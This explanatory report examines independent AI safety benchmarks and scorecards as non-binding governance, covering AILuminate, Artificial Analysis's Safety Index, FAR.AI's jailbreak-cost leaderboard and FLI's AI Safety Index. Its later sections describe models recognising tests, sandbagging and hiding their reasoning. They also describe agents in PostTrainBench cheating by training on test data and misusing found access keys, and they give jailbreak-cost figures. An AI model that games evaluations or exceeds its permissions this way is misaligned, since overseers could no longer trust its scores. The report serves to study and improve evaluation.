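# Independent benchmarking of AI systems as a non-binding governance mechanism

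## What independent benchmarks are and how they could govern without force

Independent benchmarking of artificial intelligence means that outsiders test AI models, or grade the companies that build them, and publish the results. These outsiders include universities, non-profit groups, commercial testing firms and government institutes. Most cannot order a developer to do anything, so any influence they have comes from the information they publish. A company with a poor score may lose customers, staff or political goodwill, and may change its model or its conduct to avoid that loss. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the changes make anyone safer.

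### The basic terms

Take an invented company, Larkfield, which has built an invented chatbot, Heron.

An *evaluation* is any structured test of an AI system. Suppose a university pays two chemists to spend a week trying to get the model Heron to explain how to make a nerve agent, and they record what they tried and how it responded. This is an evaluation, possibly a very informative one, but nobody can compare the result with another model's because the chemists improvised.

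A *benchmark* replaces improvisation with a fixed set of tasks or criteria and a scoring rule, which testers apply to several systems or companies to compare them. The university now writes 1,000 harmful requests, sends them all to Heron and to eleven rival models, and counts how many each model declines. Heron declines 870, a refusal rate of 87%. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) counts a dataset and a metric as a benchmark only once a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way of comparing methods, so a test that only its inventor runs doesn't qualify. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats automated benchmarks as one type of evaluation, useful when time or expertise is short but unable to meet every objective.

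A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. Heron ranks fourth of twelve. If a rival then releases a model that scores 90%, Heron drops to fifth, even though it hasn't changed.

A *scorecard* grades the company. It checks whether Larkfield protects employees who report problems and whether it publishes a safety framework, meaning a policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a risk reaches a set threshold. The graders might give Larkfield a C+ without testing Heron.

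*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an *audit* as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. If Larkfield has told the public that it tested Heron for chemical-weapons risk before release, the auditor asks to see the test logs. An audit may involve no comparison with other companies.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise. A press release's claim that Heron "underwent independent evaluation" could therefore refer to the chemists' week, the 1,000 requests or the audit,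 which support very different conclusions.

Benchmarks began as measures of performance, such as how much a model knows or how well it does arithmetic. Researchers later built them for harmful social bias and for willingness to help with dangerous requests. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 54 benchmarking studies tied to language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. Scorecards for companies came later than benchmarks for models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, first appeared in 2023, and the AI Safety Index, which grades safety practices, followed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places itself among the tools used both to study AI companies and to shape them.

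### Independent in what respect

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. An evaluator can have some of these freedoms without others, so it helps to consider funding, governance, test design and freedom to publish separately.

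If Larkfield pays the university, it can stop the payments, and it can also withdraw any free use of Heron it provides. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can take them away.

Governance concerns who owns the evaluator, who appoints its directors, and where its staff recently worked or hope to work next. A testing firm half-owned by Larkfield would have a governance problem even if a foundation funded all its work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs, in either direction.

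Helping to write a test, or even designing it, may not make an evaluator fully independent. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They distinguish authority over content (supplying tasks, data or languages) from authority over the framework (deciding what counts as harm and how to score it). In the twelve African evaluation projects they also studied, evaluators who designed the test but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers worked from documents.

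An evaluator can be independent in every other respect and still not be free to publish. The university may have its own money, board and 1,000 requests, but have signed a contract that lets Larkfield delay the report. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write more broadly that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what gets published and how people interpret it.

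*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that different measures address different threats to independence. It suggests that evaluators disclose financial and personal conflicts, and it separately warns against excessive developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records. Disclosing who paid the university, for example, would not limit Larkfield's right to delay the report.

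### A rating, a licence and a promise

*Soft governance* is influence on conduct through information, norms and reputation, without legally enforceable duties. Suppose Larkfield's AI system, Heron, ought to refuse 95% of harmful requests. A regulator could make that figure a legally enforceable condition of Larkfield's licence to sell Heron. Larkfield could instead promise 95% on its own website, but it would then set the target, check the result and decide what to say about a miss. A published independent rating combines features of both. Outsiders measure the refusal rate, so Larkfield can't pick the number, but a score of 87% carries no penalty and Larkfield can keep selling Heron.

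The weakness of unenforced promises is fairly well documented. In 2023 the White House began collecting eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, with no way to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83% and Apple 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. On protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

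A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation. A company could guard its weights closely without disclosing how, so the study is better evidence that companies don't report on their promises than that they broke them. It also shows how outsiders can rate companies using the companies' own promises as the standard.

The line between soft and hard governance shifts over time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that early norms about access and disclosure can act as "soft law", shaping what formal oversight can realistically require later. Developers have disagreed about where the line should fall. When the US telecommunications agency NTIA gathered comments for its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on pre-deployment testing.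 Under a more recent law, Illinois will require yearly third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

### The causal chain

A published score with no legal force can reduce harm only if five things happen in order: someone takes a valid measurement, they publish it, an audience cares about it, the developer changes something in response, and that change reduces harm.

The first step that can fail is the measurement. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. If Heron refuses blunt requests but complies when a user presents the same request as a scene in a novel, its 87% mostly reflects how the test requests were phrased. Sampling error matters too. If the 1,000 requests are a random draw from all the harmful requests people might make, the margin of error on 87% is about two percentage points either way, and a rival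 that scores 88% may be no safer. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results. A failure in measurement is worse than a failure at a later step, because the later steps may all work and push Larkfield hard in the wrong direction.

If the results aren't published, Larkfield may still learn of a problem and fix it quietly, but nobody outside Larkfield can press for the fix or tell whether it happened. If only the good results are published, readers will think better of Heron than the full results justify.

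If no audience cares, the report is a document on a website. The possible audiences differ a good deal in what they want:

- Customers can use a score to choose between models without running their own tests.
- The press can turn a ranking into a headline, and a safety framework rarely makes one.
- Investors may read a bad result as a forecast of lawsuits or lost contracts.
- Employees may raise the result inside the company, or leave over it.
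- Rival developers can advertise the gap, or copy whatever the leader did.
- Lawmakers can cite scores as evidence or write benchmarks into statute, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points to several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that already use them.

These audiences won't necessarily all push towards safety. A customer has good reason to care whether Heron leaks their data, but much less reason to care whether it helps a stranger make a nerve agent, since the harm falls on somebody else. A chatbot that refuses a lot is also annoying to use. For risks that fall on other people, lawmakers, employees and the press probably matter more than buyers.

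The developer may then decline to change. Larkfield could dispute the test, wait for the news to pass, or decide that bad publicity costs less than retraining Heron.

Larkfield could also respond to the benchmark without reducing the harm. The standard example is Volkswagen. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recalls how the company's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the vehicle's performance during it, which left the air no cleaner. Larkfield could do the same by training Heron on requests that resemble the university's 1,000. The refusal rate would rise to 97%, but anyone with bad intentions could get around the refusals by rephrasing.

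If each of the five steps in the chain has an 80% chance of working, given that the earlier steps worked, the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time. At 50% per step, it succeeds about 3% of the time. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones. Perfecting the measurement while leaving the other four steps at 80% raises the total only from 33% to 41%. Having several audiences improves the odds. If three audiences each had a 40% chance of caring and decided independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one cared. The real chance would be lower because the audiences read the same headlines, so their decisions aren't fully independent.

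### Accountability or advertising

In *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, a July 2025 CSIS report, Jensen and Reynolds argue for benchmarks as a form of public accountability. They borrow an idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, that equal and separate citizens are weak on their own and that voluntary associations are the remedy. They see a new version of this weakness in officials and voters who accept an AI system's advice with no means of checking it. They argue that neither companies nor government agencies should be the sole judge of AI systems, because companies have a financial reason to oversell their systems and agencies have a political reason to hide the failures of systems they have adopted. They want universities, think tanks and local groups to build tests in the fields they know, publish the results and press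 for changes.

Their own example is a benchmark of foreign-policy decisions. Some models, including DeepSeek V2 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, recommended force more readily than others, especially when advising democracies such as the United States and the United Kingdom. A defence ministry would want to know about this tendency, which an exam-style benchmark would probably have missed.

The argument is weaker on whether publishing results would prompt a response. Jensen and Reynolds rely on research into corporate social responsibility, in which firms changed their practices under public pressure "in some circumstances". They concede that large companies can game leaderboards and that evaluation reports can go unread. They also cite historical work on Weimar Germany, where the Nazi party co-opted parts of a lively civil society, so having many civic associations guarantees nothing by itself.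 Their remedies are foundation money, congressional hearings, public funding and legal incentives for companies to take part. These are sensible, but three of the four come from the state, and the mechanism is meant to be free of government control.

CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* expresses the hope that benchmarks will compete in "a marketplace of standards" and help companies and officials update their beliefs about how well AI systems perform. Whether that works depends on who chooses among the benchmarks. If developers choose which ones to advertise, the benchmarks that make their systems look good will become the most widely used.

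That worry leads to the rival expectation that benchmarks mostly produce marketing and racing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how laboratories that beat the best existing score gain praise, downloads, citations and public trust, which pushes everyone else to design systems that can compete on the same test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that whoever designs a benchmark decides which capabilities it measures, how to weight them and when to retire it, and so shapes what investors, regulators and the public count as progress. It also holds that most of the organisations behind the leading tests are tied to the systems they test through employment, funding or access. On this view, the problem is that Larkfield cares very much about its place on the leaderboard.

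Both camps expect developers to respond to scores, but they disagree about how. Much depends on which response is easiest. If the easiest way to raise Heron's refusal rate is to make Heron harder to misuse, competition for a higher rank is welcome, and the advertising that comes with it is a minor drawback. If it is easier to train on the style of the test, the same competition wastes effort and misleads buyers. Scores would rise in either case, so telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the test, such as a specific change that Larkfield attributes to an outside finding, or fewer failures on requests it had no chance to prepare for.

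## How model tests become safety scores, and what the scores miss

A refusal rate like Heron's 87% depends on which harms the testers chose to ask about, how they wrote the requests, which answers they counted as failures and how they combined thousands of verdicts into one figure. A different choice at any of these steps would give the same model a different score. AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots, is a convenient example because its makers have published most of the steps. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers that grew out of a project for measuring how fast AI systems run.

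### From a list of harms to a grade

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of 12 hazard categories, ranging from violent crime, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons to defamation, privacy and specialised advice. A written standard then defines a violation in each category, and a model's score depends heavily on these definitions. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a statement is defamatory only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Medical or legal advice is a violation mainly when it lacks a disclaimer, so a chatbot could probably give poor medical advice and still pass if it told the user to see a doctor.

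The choice of harms can affect a safety score more than the choice of model. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) used a tool called Aymara AI to score models in several areas of harm. The average model scored 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, a gap of 71 points. Averaged over all the areas, the best model scored 86.2% and the worst 52.4%, a gap of only 34 points. A benchmark that drew nine-tenths of its requests from misinformation and one-tenth from privacy would give the average model 89%, while an even split would give it 60%. The study recommends the tool it used, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but the gaps are wide enough that the general point doesn't depend on them.

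MLCommons has more than 24,000 test requests for each language. Half are public, for practice, and half are hidden, for the official test. People or software wrote them to imitate malicious or vulnerable users with at most moderate knowledge of the subject. None is a recording of a real malicious user. Each request is a single message that gets a single reply, so the test can't detect harms that build up over a long conversation.

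The answers come from whatever system the testers connect to, which may include filters as well as a model. MLCommons gave Mistral Large, a French company's model, a grade of Fair when it answered alone and Good when a filter checked its output. The smaller Ministral 8B also rose one grade with a filter. A grade therefore applies to a specific combination of model and filters, and a customer who buys the model without the filter gets the lower-graded system.

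AILuminate then uses several language models tuned for the job to decide which answers violate the standard, because human readers would be slow and expensive at this scale. People check a small share of the verdicts.

The last step turns the share of violating answers into one of five grades. Four of them depend on a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the two best-performing small open-weight models (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters whose files anyone can download).

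| Grade | Share of answers that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

In the first round, on models from 2024, four of the 15 systems got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The top four included Gemma 2 9b, a small model that anyone can download, and two of Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got Good.

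A lay reader can understand a relative grade immediately, since Good means roughly as safe as the better small models that anyone can get. But the standard changes as those models improve. If Heron gives violating answers 10% of the time and the reference 8%, Heron is Good. If next year's small models get down to 5%, an unchanged Heron becomes Fair. A regulator might want this, because expectations ought to rise, but nobody can compare grades from different years without knowing the reference rate for each.

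A system graded "Good" can also fail often. On the charts in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the boundaries between grades are 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference system that gives violating answers about 15.4% of the time. A system that fails on one request in five would be graded Good.

The judge's mistakes can substantially distort a relative grade. Suppose the reference system violates the standard on 3% of the 12,000 hidden requests and Heron on 1%, a third of the reference's rate, which should earn Heron a Very Good. If the judge misses 10% of the violating answers and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones, it will count about 557 violations for the reference and 346 for Heron. The ratio rises to 0.62, and Heron gets a Good. This happens because both systems receive almost the same number of false alarms, which moves the ratio towards one. The top grade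 is affected most, since Excellent allows fewer than 12 counted violations and this judge would wrongly flag 240 answers from a flawless chatbot.

Those error rates are invented, but the actual judge makes enough errors that MLCommons warns against using its jailbreak benchmark for high-stakes decisions until the judge's error rates improve. No system got an Excellent in the first round or the jailbreak round, and the judge may be part of the reason.

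Sampling error is a smaller worry. With 12,000 requests, the margin on a 3% violation rate is about 0.3 percentage points either way. If the requests divide evenly among the 12 hazards, the margin grows to about one point for any one hazard. A buyer who cares about a single hazard, such as self-harm, is therefore relying on a much less precise figure than the overall grade.

MLCommons' overview lists the safety benchmark as v1.0, but insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) lists the February 2025 release as v1.1. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists the safety test in English, French and Chinese and reports 109 models benchmarked across the AILuminate family. The jailbreak benchmark is a v0.5 draft, and MLCommons planned to release v1.0 in the first quarter of 2026.

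A *jailbreak* is any technique that gets a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak benchmark grades each system twice, once on ordinary harmful requests and once on requests that use such techniques. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade on the jailbreak requests, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. No system scored above Good. The ordinary grade is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot responds when someone tries to get past its safeguards.

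MLCommons replaced the systems' names in these results with labels such as "De-Identified System 17", as is its policy for benchmarks still in development. This is fair to the companies while the judge is unreliable, but it also prevents outsiders from pressing a company over its score.

### Weighing refusals against answers

AILuminate counts only violating answers, so a chatbot that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would be rated Excellent even though it would be useless. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tried to correct for this in the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index tests each model on harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same subjects, then averages the results, giving more weight to the refusals. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks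 whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

The simplest average of this kind is

S = wR + (1 − w)C

where R is the refusal rate on harmful requests, C is the share of harmless requests the model answers, and w is the weight on refusals, between 0 and 1. Take two invented models. Model A is cautious: it refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones. Model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. Two chatbots with fixed habits are useful for comparison.

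| System | R | C | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 70 | 84 | 92.4 |
| Model B | 90 | 95 | 92.5 | 91 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 20 |

With equal weights, B leads by 8.5 points, but with a weight of 0.8 on refusals, A leads by 1.4. The order flips at a weight of about 0.76. The choice of weight alone decides which model is "safest", and it is a value judgement because, at 0.8, one extra point of refusals is worth four points of helpfulness.

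A single weight can't be right for every kind of harm. Suppose a million requests arrive and 1,000 of them are harmful. Model A lets 20 harmful requests through and refuses about 300,000 harmless ones. Model B lets 100 through and refuses about 50,000. Choosing A stops 80 more harmful requests but refuses 250,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 3,100 for each harmful request stopped. That is probably worthwhile for nerve agents but absurd for rude jokes. In real use, the number of harmless requests refused would be much lower, because those in the tests deliberately resemble harmful ones and most everyday requests don't. The Safety Index avoids some of the difficulty of using a single weight by covering only harms that almost everyone condemns, which the firm chose with advice from industry partners.

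The table also shows that averaging doesn't fully solve the problem it was meant to solve. At a weight of 0.8, the chatbot that refuses everything scores 80, while a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones scores 79.

One alternative is to score pairs of tasks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes a test called NESSiE that gives a model credit only if it withholds forbidden information *and* provides permitted information on the matching task. A model that refuses everything scores zero. If each model's successes on the two halves were independent, A would score about 69 and B about 86, so B would rank ahead without anybody choosing a weight. Adopting this rule still involves a value judgement, because it treats a useless refusal and a dangerous answer as equal failures.

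The Safety Index omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where context matters too much. Artificial Analysis plans to add these later. The launch article also mentions recent incidents in which models caused harm by pursuing their assigned goals too persistently. The index measures whether a model declines a bad request, so an agent that does damage while carrying out an innocent one would lose no points.

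Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This reasonably reflects what someone determined to misuse a model would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter off. But for a hospital that plans to run an open model behind a good filter, the score would understate how safe the system is.

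### The price of breaking a model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, uses a different unit altogether. Its leaderboard estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines as a reusable attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The fields include chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions and published the results on 29 July 2026:

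- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: no universal jailbreak found, and an estimated cost above $14,000 if one exists.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: less than $300.
- Grok 4.5: $58 for an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 for cyber attacks alone.

A refusal rate could not have shown this gap of more than a hundredfold. Percentages stop at 100, so two models that refuse 97% and 99% of plain requests look nearly the same, even if one can be broken in an afternoon and the other can't. The effort needed to break a model has no upper limit, and it relates more directly to how many people could get through, which is what a defender wants to know.

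The dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find for someone using FAR.AI's own tools with little effort, and are unrelated to what anyone would pay for the attack. FAR.AI calls them optimistic, because for some models expertise multiplied the number of working attacks by ten. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound set by the extent of the search. That is not a large sum for a well-funded group, and other attackers can reuse a universal jailbreak once the first has paid to find it.

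Like AILuminate, this rule leaves out harmless requests. Our chatbot that refuses everything would be impossible to break at any price. This useless product would get the top grade from AILuminate and the top place on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but a visibly imperfect score on the Safety Index. A real model that is overcautious also gains on AILuminate and the leaderboard.

FAR.AI ranks models from least to most secure because it expects attackers who are blocked by one model to try another. On this view, the widely available model with the weakest safeguards sets the level of danger for everybody. If that's right, improving Claude's safeguards does little to reduce the total risk while Grok's remain easy to break, and the least secure model's result is the most useful one on the leaderboard. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards based on this reasoning. The argument is strongest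 for harms where any capable model would do, and weaker where only the best models could really help an attacker.

### What an average hides

Many published safety scores are averages of several tests, and an average can hide the result that matters most. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined five existing benchmarks at Stanford University and tested 24 models on them, because each developer was reporting a different handful of tests. They noted that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 had by then been used to evaluate the leading models.

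Running every model through the same tests was a clear improvement, but averaging the results can hide a low score on one test. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies, took scores from HELM Safety in November 2025. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 out of 1 and Grok 4 averaged 0.84, but on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok 4 scored 0.40.

The other four tests hide this because nearly everyone passes them. All six of the models with results scored at least 0.92 on each of the four. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on those four is 0.98, the same as GPT-5's, although its HarmBench score was only 0.65. Four-fifths of the final figure therefore came from tests that could hardly tell the models apart. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists one of the four as *saturated*, meaning that scores have bunched so close to the top that the test no longer separates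 models. (XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.)

Averages across types of harm have the same defect. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute in which it took five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. The developers had evidently put their effort where they thought the danger was greatest. That seems a sound priority, but a single score per model would hide it, just as it hides weaknesses.

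The simple remedy is to publish the component scores along with the overall score, as AILuminate, HELM Safety and FAR.AI all do. This helps specialists but probably not anyone else, because a headline has room for only one number.

### Do the tests measure safety?

Construct validity is a harder problem than the arithmetic, because a score can be calculated correctly and still measure something other than safety.

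Benchmarks use the same words for different things. Solanke recorded how each benchmark in the catalogue defines its measures and found three that report a "safety score". One requires that a model leak no forbidden information, another gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for a particular user, and the third is a weighted measure of medical safety. Refusal measures also differ. Some reward a model for refusing harmful requests, some penalise it for refusing safe ones, and one rewards it for abstaining when it is unsure.

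"Attack success rate" is less objective than it sounds, because some benchmarks count every successful attack, others count each successful strategy once, and others grade by severity. Suppose testers make 100 attempts on Heron and ten succeed, all through the same trick. A press release could truthfully report a 10% success rate using the first method or a single weakness using the second.

A benchmark may also do the opposite and publish several measures under different names, all drawn from almost the same data, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Solanke concedes that the case rests on examples, without a systematic count of how often different measures share a name. Even so, the examples give readers good reason to ignore any comparison between scores from two benchmarks until they have checked both definitions.

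Ren and colleagues named a second threat to validity, "safetywashing", in a 2024 paper. They compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capability, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports that the two were strongly correlated. If that holds for a given benchmark, a developer can raise a model's "safety" score by making the model larger and more capable, then advertise the increase as safety work.

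BBQ, another of the five tests in HELM Safety, shows how this could happen. It measures social bias by asking questions about short passages. A model that reads more carefully will probably get more of them right, even if nobody has worked on its biases, so the score partly reflects reading comprehension.

Later evidence suggests that the worry applies to some safety tests but hardly to others. Davies reported that capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097), and credited the gains in resistance to engineering investment. The time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though the institute eventually broke every system it tested. In late 2025, Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* similarly reported that Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks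 but trailed other leading models on safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less capable but ranked first on safety. FAR.AI's results also fit this pattern, since two of the four leading models it tested could be broken for less than $300.

These findings are compatible with those of Ren and colleagues, who studied a different and older set of tests. A model scores well on questions about bias or ethics by knowing the right answer, and knowledge grows with capability. Resistance to attack depends on filters, monitoring and training that a developer has to pay for separately. Tests of that resistance are much more useful for soft governance, because a company can't climb the ranking just by doing what it would have done anyway. Benchmark makers could help by publishing the correlation with capability next to every safety score, which would take them very little effort.

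A third gap is coverage. Of Solanke's 195 benchmarks, 165 are in English only. According to the Joint Research Centre review just mentioned, most tests examine text only once, while models also handle images and sound and interact over time with people and other software. AILuminate's maker, MLCommons, advises readers in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* not to rely on the benchmark alone and to look for assessments by qualified third parties too.

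### Models that recognise a test

A test of the right behaviour might still mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Test recognition* is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. A model may recognise a benchmark because the requests are artificial, arrive one at a time with no earlier conversation, and often state a criminal purpose more bluntly than real criminals would.

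Suppose Heron refuses 97% of harmful requests that look like test items and 80% of those that look like messages from real people. The university will report 97%. Sending ten times as many requests in the same style would only make the wrong figure more precise. A rival that refuses 90% of both kinds would rank below Heron, even though it is the safer product. Unlike in the Volkswagen case, this gap could arise without anyone at Larkfield intending it, through training that rewards refusals on test-like requests.

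Scores can also be misleadingly low. Some tests measure whether a model *could* do something dangerous, such as help design a weapon, so a low score is reassuring. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites research showing that people can program models to underperform on such tests, a practice researchers call *sandbagging*. In both cases, the published result makes the model look safer than it is.

An evaluator could check whether a model recognizes tests by sending it the same request in two forms, one with the usual marks of a test and one made to look like ordinary use, and comparing the refusal rates. A large gap would be evidence that it does, but a small one proves less because the evaluator may have failed to remove all the clues. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a related method in its Decision Index, which rates models that make routine decisions for businesses. It asks 120 questions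 in several equivalent versions, with the options reordered or a yes-or-no question negated, and measures how consistent the answers remain. This tests sensitivity to wording, which is a simpler problem, but the same design would also apply to test recognition.

Another method is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. This works only while the reasoning is an accurate record. Solanke describes CoT-Control, a benchmark that tests whether models can hide or manipulate what they disclose in their reasoning, and reports that current models still appear limited in their ability to do so. A test that inspects only final answers would not detect an improvement in this ability.

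AI agents act on computers over many steps, so they can exploit the environment in which they are tested. In PostTrainBench, another benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, agents had to improve a smaller model with limited computing power. Some trained it on the test data. Others downloaded a model that someone else had already improved, or misused access keys they found. The benchmark's scoring therefore had to include checks for cheating. A safety benchmark for agents will need similar checks, or a high score may reflect how well the agent got round the test.

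### Hidden questions and regular renewal

Benchmark makers know about most of these weaknesses, and their most common response is to keep some of the questions secret. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that developers can use the public half of AILuminate's requests to improve their systems, while the hidden half guards against systems that have merely been fitted to the test. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, mainly so that nobody can use them to do harm.

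Artificial Analysis has also made its other rankings rely more on private material. In October, it rebuilt its general capability index so that 60% of it rests on private tests or withheld answers, a majority for the first time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, it raised the private share of the Decision Index from 25% to 45%, giving protection against gaming as a reason. Its Safety Index, launched a few weeks later, still takes four of its five components from public tests. Developers would therefore find it easier to prepare for the safety ranking than for the capability ranking, when it seems the safety ranking should be the harder one to prepare for.

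Keeping some requests secret works well against memorised answers. If Heron scores much better on AILuminate's practice requests than on the hidden ones, MLCommons can see that something is wrong. Secrecy works less well against tuning a model to the test's style, because the practice and hidden requests share that style and Heron would improve on both. For the same reason, it does nothing to stop a model recognising that it is being tested. The hidden requests can also leak, because anyone who tests a closed model through the developer's own service sends them to the developer, and has to rely on a contract or the developer's goodwill that nobody will keep them.

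Secret questions also make the evaluator less accountable, because outsiders can't check whether a hidden request is ambiguous, whether the judge marked it sensibly or whether the set favours one company's habits. Readers may well want to check, since AILuminate's working group includes people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose systems it may grade. Publishing a sample and then retiring those questions would be a fair compromise, and the public practice set already provides some of this transparency.

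The other response is to update the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis dropped a safety test called WildGuardTest from the Decision Index because scores had saturated, and it removed saturated and public questions from one of its knowledge tests. MLCommons plans to update its jailbreak benchmark regularly as new attacks appear. Without updates, a misuse benchmark would soon measure defence against outdated attacks.

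However, scores from a renewed test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If Larkfield scored 87% on the old version and 82% on the new one, the model may have got worse or the questions may have got harder. An evaluator can find out which by running old models on the new test, which costs money, or by keeping a separate scale for trends. Artificial Analysis launched such a scale for capability, the Progress Index, in October. For soft governance, comparable scores are worth the expense, because pressure on a company depends on being able to say whether it has improved.

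Most benchmarks get no such care. Of the 195 in Solanke's catalogue, 137 have stale code repositories and 96 have stale datasets. Researchers get credit for publishing new benchmarks but very little for maintaining old ones, so the tests that developers have had longest to study are often unmaintained.

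## How scorecards grade companies' safety practices

Scorecards grade how companies behave, such as whether they would rush out a model without testing it or fire an employee who objected. A company might do either even if its current model does well on every safety benchmark. The most widely reported scorecard is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. In a two-page summary, the institute explains that competition may reward profit over safety, and that visible, comparable grades should create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

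### From evidence to a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French firm Mistral, and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | One of the things reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test models before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | How the company governs military use of its models |
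| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether risk limits are measurable |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Whether there is a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | How well the company protects whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

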